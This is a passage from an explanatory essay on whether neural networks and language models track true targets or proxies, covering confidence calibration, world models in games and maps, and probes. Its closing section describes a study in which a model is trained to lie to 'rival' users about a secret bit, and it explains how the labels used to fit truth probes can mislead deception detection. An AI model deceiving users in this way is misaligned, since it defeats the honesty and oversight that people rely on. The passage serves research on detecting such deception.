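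On the strength of that increase, one might conclude that the models had learned to recognise what they know. Yax and colleagues checked this by comparing the predictions with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero if one option has all the probability and largest if all options are equally likely. Consistency is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

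Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong one and 0.01 to each of the others. Its chance of being correct is 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the entropy H is about 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168, and log 4 is about 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. If the model had given 0.97 to the correct option, the consistency would be the same, but the chance of being correct would be 0.97.

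Firmly wrong answers like this one separate the two quantities in the data. The correlations on held-out topics for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, were as follows.

| Questions used for training and testing | Correlation of the prediction with the chance of being correct | Correlation of the prediction with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

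On the medical questions, the model predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. It also never predicted a chance of success below 25%, although its actual chance was often lower. On the arithmetic questions, its predictions almost perfectly tracked its chance of being correct. The other models mostly showed the same contrast, and the MMLU-Pro results resembled the medical ones.

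One would expect the 25% floor from a predictor that uses only the distribution of the model's answers. Suppose the model's probabilities are right on average, so that options given a probability of 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. With no other information about a question, the best prediction of the model's chance of answering correctly is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ pᵢ². This sum rises as the answers become more concentrated, and with four options it can't fall below 1/4. For the question above it is about 0.94, although the actual chance is 0.01. Yax and colleagues make the similar point, informally, that a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

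Whether the predictions followed correctness or consistency seems to have depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than correctness. Models trained on medical or academic questions also followed consistency on arithmetic, even though a model might more easily tell how hard a sum is. The researchers measured the distance from the training data for 38,581 test questions. The further away a question was, the more closely the prediction tended to match consistency instead of the chance of being correct.

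The two signals also emerged at different times. On every set of questions, the correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed steady. On the medical and academic questions, the predictions at first followed consistency more than correctness, both for training questions and for held-out topics. Later, the predictions for training questions came to match the chance of being correct almost perfectly, but those for held-out topics kept following consistency. On arithmetic, this early phase was very brief, and the predictions soon followed correctness on the held-out topic too.

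This suggests that the models first learned to detect how concentrated their answers were and then learned how well they had done on particular questions. Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to introspection and the second to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer. A model's record on one-digit addition helps it predict its success at one-digit multiplication, but its record in pharmacology helps much less with questions about eye disease.

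The readout may simply have copied consistency from the end of the network, where the activations directly determine the answer probabilities. To test this, the researchers retrained the models with the readout halfway through the network. The overall correlation with the chance of being correct fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the predictions on medical questions still followed consistency more closely (0.88) than correctness (0.76). The advantage for correctness on arithmetic largely disappeared.

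Unlike the agent in CoinRun, these models did see disagreement cases in training, because they were firmly wrong on many of the training questions. They learned to predict failure on those questions and similar ones, but did not learn a general way to recognise a firm mistake. The difference may be that the coin's position is visible on the screen, whereas a model's internal states need not differ between a firm false belief and a firm true one. The results come from fairly small models answering factual questions without written reasoning, and a model that can work through a problem has more chances to notice an error.

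### Whether stated confidence follows correctness

The stated percentages in that study were almost useless before training, but those from other models are sometimes much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and had each model state its confidence with its answer. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet only eight on the 99 questions that counted.

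*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports results for six leading models on a task that involved attributing answers to authors of different ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was positive but only 0.12.

A model with good overall results can also fail on a particular kind of case. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1-nano choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression for invented patients. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 overall. But when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline and also included signs of depression, the model was right only 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. That result comes from nine trials,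 using three patients with three wordings each.

Some of the variation probably comes from the kinds of mistakes a test produces. Concentration is a good guide to correctness when a model's errors are mostly guesses, but a poor one when they are mostly firm misconceptions. Even on the trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that for four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further attempts repeated the original wrong answer.

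Agreement among a model's answers seems to be a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. At least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77% of the sets from GPT-4.1, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its sets, and the most common answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model therefore gave consistent answers more often, but each model's answers were both consistent and right in only about 40% of all its sets.

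Besides correctness or consistency, stated confidence can also track whether a model will commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, the confidence ratings predicted this later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did not reliably predict one better than the other.

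A gap like this could arise even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below a certain level of confidence, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, even though some of its confident answers would be wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for in the four models that answered without written reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test assumes that the answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. This seems reasonable for these four models, whose answer probabilities predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did, but less so for models that reason at length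 before answering.

Another way to test confidence is to hold the answer fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers the same but reworded the request for a confidence rating, and between 4% and 9% of the ratings crossed a threshold of 0.8. Confidence that tracked correctness would not have changed in either experiment.

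Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test on the chest X-rays by blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Some correct answers changed and others did not. The models had been no more confident in the answers that depended on the marked area, so a doctor could not use their confidence to tell which answers relied on the relevant evidence. These experiments all compare confidence with facts outside the model, whereas concept-injection tests compare a model's report with a state that researchers planted inside it.

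A model's confidence can be useful even when it follows a proxy. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its chances before starting each problem and rate its answer after each attempt. They used these ratings to decide whether it should try again, which raised its score across three hard benchmarks from 48.3% to 56.9%. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since making four attempts at every problem and combining them gave 53.7%, while the selective method averaged 2.4 attempts. The ratings were less useful for picking the best of several attempts at the same problem, so the researchers hid them when choosing the final answer.

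Scoring errors can distort all these comparisons, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues had to correct the scores of four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first reported that less accurate models had answer probabilities that were more informative about whether their answers were correct. He withdrew the claim after finding that his scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because they were inside longer sentences. After the correction, the most informative probabilities still carried about twice as much information about correctness as the least informative, but a model's accuracy did not reliably predict how informative its probabilities were.

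### Proxies that nobody separated

Failure on cases where target and proxy disagree is strong evidence that a system relies on the proxy if it does well on otherwise similar cases and makes the errors that following the proxy would produce. Both Hans and the CoinRun agent met these conditions. Success is harder to interpret because it is evidence only against the proxies that the test separated from the target.

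Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* recounts that a commission of 13 experts investigated Hans before Pfungst published his results and found no evidence of trickery. The commission was apparently right, since the questioners moved their heads unintentionally. Its finding was evidence against deliberate signals, but it was equally compatible with involuntary signals and with a horse that could do arithmetic.

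*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar result for COVID-19 detectors, even though the researchers had tried to remove known confounders. They avoided large age differences between the groups of patients, left out images copied from low-resolution documents, and cropped each picture to the lungs. The networks still learned to use cues tied to the source of the data. The researchers could only suggest possible cues, such as whether patients were standing or lying down, or the signature of an X-ray machine in a COVID-19 ward.

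A more encouraging study of confidence leaves the same kind of gap. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they knew the answer to a question, and tested them by asking the question separately. They first had to deal with the simple proxy of always saying "yes". A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can match its own results 90% of the time by doing this. Gemini 3 Flash said "yes" to 96% of the questions and matched its results on 91%, the highest figure of any model in the main comparison.

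The researchers therefore used a measure from psychology called d′, which compares how often a model says "yes" to questions it gets right and to questions it gets wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If a model says "yes" equally often in both cases, d′ is zero, whatever that share is. Gemini had matched its own results more often than GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had matched theirs, but its d′ was lower, at 0.68. Training raised the d′ of one small model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.29 to 1.02.

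Park and colleagues then tested for other proxies. The models might have judged by how familiar a question looked, so the researchers taught them fictional facts and asked about those. They also used questions from other sources and in other languages. The improvement carried over in each case, which makes it unlikely that the models had learned only patterns specific to one benchmark.

But a model that said "yes" whenever its answers were concentrated would probably pass these tests too. Learning a fictional fact should make its answers more concentrated, just as learning a real one would, and the signal would be available in any language. To separate this proxy from knowledge, a tester would need to check whether the model still says "yes" on questions it firmly gets wrong, in subjects far from its training.

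## Models trained in worlds with known rules

An artificial world with fixed rules makes it much easier to test whether a system tracks the target or a proxy. A program can calculate the true state after every step, list every legal move, check whether two histories lead to the same state, and generate as many cases as the tester needs in which the proxy and the target differ. With photographs or medical questions, the tester has to guess which proxies the system might follow and then look for such cases. Researchers have used board games, street maps and simulated planets. They typically train a network to predict the next item, or *token*, in long lists of moves or positions, and then test whether it tracks the state of the world that produced them.

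### What legal moves leave out

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a simple world of this kind, a row of five positions called a lattice. A marker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. The network receives the moves but not the positions.

A common test is whether a network's most probable next move is legal. All five kinds of network in the study passed every time. But staying put is legal everywhere, so a program that always predicted "stay" would also pass.

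A stricter test requires the network to give some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. A single prediction still can't distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4, because they allow the same three moves, but longer sequences can. From position 3 the marker can move twice in either direction, while from position 2 it can move left only once and from position 4 it can move right only once. Suppose the marker starts at position 1. After "right, right, left" it is at position 2 and can move left again, but after "right, left" it is back at position 1 and can't. A network that predicts perfectly after every history must identify different legal moves in these two cases, although the legal moves were the same one move earlier.

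Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove a general version of this. A model that gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens after every legal history can generate exactly the sequences that the world allows. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, provided the description of the world contains no redundant states. As in Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with deeper goals, success over longer sequences reveals more about the world.

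The proof requires perfect prediction, and nearly perfect prediction guarantees very little. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the game, picks a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Perfect prediction also doesn't show when the network works out the position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step. It could recount the moves whenever the position matters instead of keeping a running record. A recurrent network passes only a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, so that summary would have to distinguish positions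 2, 3 and 4.

### Planetary orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

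The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained the transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Planets move little between readings, so even repeating a planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against the average position in each orbit. Compared with that method, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

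The researchers then *fine-tuned* the transformer, training it further on a new task with much less data. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five random samples of its predictions and ran each through a program that searches for a formula to fit the numbers. The program found a different formula each time and never found Newton's. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leaves out distance. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple method that predicted forces from the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from all five of those samples.

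The five formulas are good evidence that no single law governed the network's predictions, but they don't show that the network contained five laws. All five came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions followed no simple rule, the program would fit the errors in each sample, and the formulas would differ for that reason alone.

The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. The transformer could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its positions, because a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the transformer only had to work out the distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements provide much more information about both masses. The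 formula derived from that transformer's predictions was still wrong, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

Part of the trouble seems to come from how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that, after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Distances and forces calculated from such a rough map would be unreliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored a better map in some nonlinear form.

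They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many earlier positions each network could use. With only two positions, force could be decoded almost perfectly from the activations (R² of about 0.999), and the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). With 100 positions the pattern reversed, at about 0.9 for force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The networks that used 100 positions predicted orbits better. A network can therefore succeed by following the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, and a tester who looked only at its predictions might conclude that it had learned Newton's theory.

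Both networks had the information needed to calculate the force. Liu and colleagues used the same sun in every simulation, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, which every network received as input. The networks differed in which quantity they had already calculated and put into a form that a linear probe could read.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. Despite its name, the method doesn't read activations. In worlds with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

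1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all histories leading to the same state have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the original network.

A network that generalises by state should give the same label to two histories that end in the same state. If they end in different states, their labels should match only about half the time, since the true labels are random. The two measures are based on these match rates:

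respecting state = probability that the predictions match, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability that the predictions match, given different states

The researchers scale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the result for an uninformative network. A network that always predicted 1 would get a perfect score for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing, and one that guessed at random would get the reverse scores.

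The study applied the method to the lattice and to the board game Othello, training five kinds of network on each. Recurrent networks, including the LSTM, and the two Mamba designs carry forward a fixed-size summary of earlier inputs. In Othello, the move a network rated most probable was legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time.

| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
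|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

On the lattice, the transformer did worst of the five trained networks on both measures. One would expect this if it recounted the moves whenever it needed the position, while the other networks had to keep the position in their summaries.

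The last row shows results for a transformer that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training on either world. On Othello, it respected state as well as the pre-trained transformer and distinguished states better. Yet the pre-trained transformer had clearly learned something about the board. When the researchers trained both to identify which colour had more discs, the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one started from random weights 75.4%. They report that networks with better results on the two measures generally adapted better to tasks of this kind. But of the five pre-trained networks, the simple recurrent network was the best at distinguishing Othello states and the worst on all three such tasks. Low values on the two measures are therefore weak evidence of how much a network has learned about the state.

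Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal moves, a grouping they call the *next-token coarsening*. On the lattice it has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. In Othello, it puts two boards together whenever they allow the same next moves, however much their discs differ.

One test for this coarsening divides pairs of histories with different states into two sets, according to whether the states allow the same legal moves. A network that tends to group states by their legal moves should distinguish states less well when those moves are the same. All five networks showed this pattern in both worlds. On the lattice, the transformer scored 0.626 for states with the same legal moves and 0.710 for states with different ones. On Othello, it scored 0.458 and 0.625. A network that generalised by legal moves alone would have scored zero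 for states with the same legal moves, so the coarsening explains only part of the failure.

A second test gave a similar result. Mamba networks fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board produced many boards that were wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of moves.

A network can tend to group states together and still keep the information that distinguishes them. Suppose a network represents the five lattice positions by the numbers 0, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 10. All five positions can still be told apart. A threshold at 4.95, for example, separates position 2 from position 3, and later layers could use that difference to predict moves perfectly over long sequences. But a readout fitted to a few examples will usually give the three middle positions the same label, because their numbers are so close. The inductive bias probe would detect this tendency, because it measures how a network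 generalises to a new task after a little training. That matters to anyone who wants to adapt the network, but the probe can't show that the state is absent.

### The board inside an Othello network

Earlier work had looked for the Othello board directly. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board from the list takes a long calculation.

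Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

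The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes misclassified about 26%. A network may not use the information that a probe can decode, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, is evidence that the board representation helps to cause the predictions.

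The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for these categories worked well, and adding a vector to the activations changed the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also finds evidence that they learn the board.

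A later analysis of how the network calculates the board, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (published online in 2024), describes a large collection of narrow rules instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the other side. In the real game, what happens to these squares depends on the colours of the discs, so this rule would be wrong on some boards unless other rules corrected it.

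Narrow rules are compatible with the probing and editing results. Many separate rules could together produce a correct representation of the position, which the model could then use. The narrowness matters mainly in unusual positions, where the necessary corrections may be missing. Random test games contain few examples of any one unusual position, so an error rate of 0.01% is weak evidence about how the model handles them.

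### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a taxi's starting point, its destination and the compass direction of every move. The transformers almost always predicted a legal next move. To test more than the next move, the researchers checked whether a model accepted the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection, a test they call *compression*. For routes that led to different intersections, they checked whether it accepted continuations that were possible from only one of the two.

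The networks did much worse on these measures. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Performance also broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours.

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the same random routes for longer, and all of them predicted a legal next move 100% of the time. The transformer with standard training had a compression score of 0.65 out of 1, and 85% of its rides with random detours were valid. They also trained one to predict its own next internal state, which rewards it for keeping a running summary of the route. It scored 0.71 on compression and 95% on detours. But the two measures don't always improve together, since a transformer trained to predict several moves ahead also scored 95% on detours but only 0.64 on compression.

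Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside one of the original study's networks, which had learned from random routes. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, matching new activations to these averages identified the intersection correctly at least nine times out of ten.

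They then tested whether the network used this position. They chose scenes in which two intersections were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the second's. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of scenes when the researchers used random intersections.

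The map also seems to include the streets. The researchers inserted the vector for an intersection and then gave the network a move. For 77% of the streets they tested, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal moves to the network's difficulty tracking the taxi's position on this map. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they partly overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This almost never happens in training but makes up about 5% of the situations in one test. Noise can then make the vector for a wrong intersection the strongest, and the network may output a move that is legal only there.

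This also changes the interpretation of the compression results. The network failed the compression test on 94 of 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, but its activations gave the correct intersection for every pair. The failures arose later, because the continuations took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers added the correct position to the activations after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and completed detours rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, so either the correction was incomplete or a weak position signal is not the only cause.

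Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, much like the lattice numbers 4.9, 5 and 5.1. If the network mistakes one of these intersections for another, the error is often harmless because the same moves are legal at both. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. The network's representation is biased towards legal moves, but it still distinguishes the states.

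Their more favourable conclusion doesn't apply to all the networks. They ran the same tests on two transformers trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Rides without an illegal move | Completed detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Nearly shortest | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

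The first two networks tracked the direction of the destination, which is a good proxy for the next move on a short route. This direction is much less useful during a detour, because the next move then also depends on which streets are available. The original study's criticism therefore seems right about these two networks but partly wrong about the third.

### Chess against an adversary

The detour test is a fairly crude way to force errors. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) designed a stronger attack in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and used it on chess. They trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a network is unsound.

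Their strongest adversary plays White against the network. It makes only legal moves, and on each turn it picks the move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The researchers started 1,000 games against each network from different ten-move openings.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Networks trained on the large collections chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary test positions. Yet the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained with the standard method on ten million random games. Chance errors can't account for that rate, because a network with a 0.25% chance of error on each of 70 moves would play an illegal move in only about 16% of games.

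A network trained by the same method on 16 million human games did much better against the adversary, making an illegal move in just under 40% of games. But human games cover a narrower range of positions, and the network's moves tended to bring play back to familiar ones. When the researchers began the games with 60 random legal moves, the adversary succeeded 86% of the time. These results show that the networks had not learned the rules in general, but not how often they would fail in normal play, where nobody is searching for their weaknesses.

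Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board, and found little sign that the networks used what the probes read. One of their adversaries chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible, but it was much less effective than the one that aimed directly at illegal replies. For the networks trained on large collections, at least 80% of the illegal moves that the first adversary provoked were also illegal on the probe's board, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule out the network's move. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move made almost no difference to its soundness.

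Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change in the activations would improve the board readout and which would improve the move. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this is only limited evidence that the board readout and the choice of move are separate. The probes also read only the last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to select a move and leave a copy in the last layer that has no further effect. The Othello researchers edited earlier layers and saw the moves change, but Balogh and Jelasity did not try a comparable edit. Their results suggest that the board in the last layer is mostly separate from the choice of move, but they don't show whether the same is true of earlier layers.

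### One picture from two networks

In all these worlds, a longer or harder test eventually exposed a difference in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues studied two networks for which no such test exists, because both produce practically the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. The activity of each internal unit across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the calculation is unusually easy to inspect.

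The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by selecting one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that generated the parents, sometimes adding new units, to produce the next generation. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Left–right symmetry appeared early in its ancestry, a face-like pattern came later, and the skull developed from that pattern.

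To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into regular layers without changing its calculations. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by *gradient descent*, the usual method, until it reproduced the skull.

The evolved network has symmetric patterns in its early layers and separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular and become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

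Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry of the face, through several unconnected calculations, and entangled because a change that should affect one feature also affects others. Braun and colleagues had shown mathematically that networks with the same outputs can have very different internal states. In the skull example, the difference apparently came from how each network arrived at its solution. Using an evolutionary algorithm doesn't seem to be enough to produce the more orderly kind of network. When researchers in an earlier study used the same algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, the resulting networks were larger and more cluttered than the originals.

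The difference matters when someone wants to change the network. A designer could probably turn the evolved network's skull into a different face by adjusting a few weights, but could not do this with the trained network. The two networks are equally good for a user who only wants this particular skull.

Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that their finding extends to large models. Their trained network learned one picture, while a language model learns from an enormous number of examples, and they accept that seeing many symmetric faces might lead a network to develop a single calculation for symmetry. They also note that large models use different architectures, which could reduce the problem or make it worse.

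Their evidence from larger models consists mostly of uneven behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned one general way of adding, or enough separate ways to cover the usual cases, and its answers alone can't show which.

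The Manhattan network is a reason to be cautious about inferring from a network's errors that its internal representation is fractured. The network trained on random routes learned a largely faithful map through ordinary gradient descent, and most of the illegal moves that Beckmann and colleagues analysed came from interference between positions on that map. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that a collection of narrow rules may explain why the maps implied by such networks' routes are incoherent.

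## Reading internal states with probes

Much of the evidence for boards and street maps inside networks came from probes. But a probe is itself a learned system, and people judge it by its score on test cases. A probe that predicts truth almost perfectly may be detecting truth in the network's activations, or some other quantity that agreed with truth in the examples used to fit it.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

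With language models, researchers often fit probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer. The most common kind of probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the activations, the w's and b are adjustable constants, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. An algorithm chooses the constants that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty for large w's.

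Researchers have to score the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it, because a weighted sum can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when there are more activations than inputs. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used 784 questions and a model with 2,048 activations per layer at each token. Kazei compressed each list of activations to 16 numbers before fitting the probe.

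A high score on new inputs rules out simple memorisation, but if cows and grass always appear together in those inputs too, the score doesn't show which of them the probe tracks.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Some researchers hope to detect deception by using probes to read the truth from a model's activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the labels used to fit such a probe can make it score below chance on a model trained to deceive. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

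In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt gives a new code for them on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value. If the bit is 1 and the code is K for 1 and L for 0, the labels are:

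| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a truth probe on those trials uses the same data as fitting a prescribed-answer probe and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

The two interpretations make opposite predictions on rival trials. Take a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1 and another whose bit is 0, and let s₁ and s₀ be the probe's scores for them. As a detector of truth, the probe has

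AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 on exactly those rival trials where the secret bit is 0, so the two trials swap roles:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

In each pair, s₁ is higher, s₀ is higher or they tie, so the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer sum to one. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the network represents. For example, suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.7 and 0.2, and two with bit 0 score 0.9 and 0.6. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

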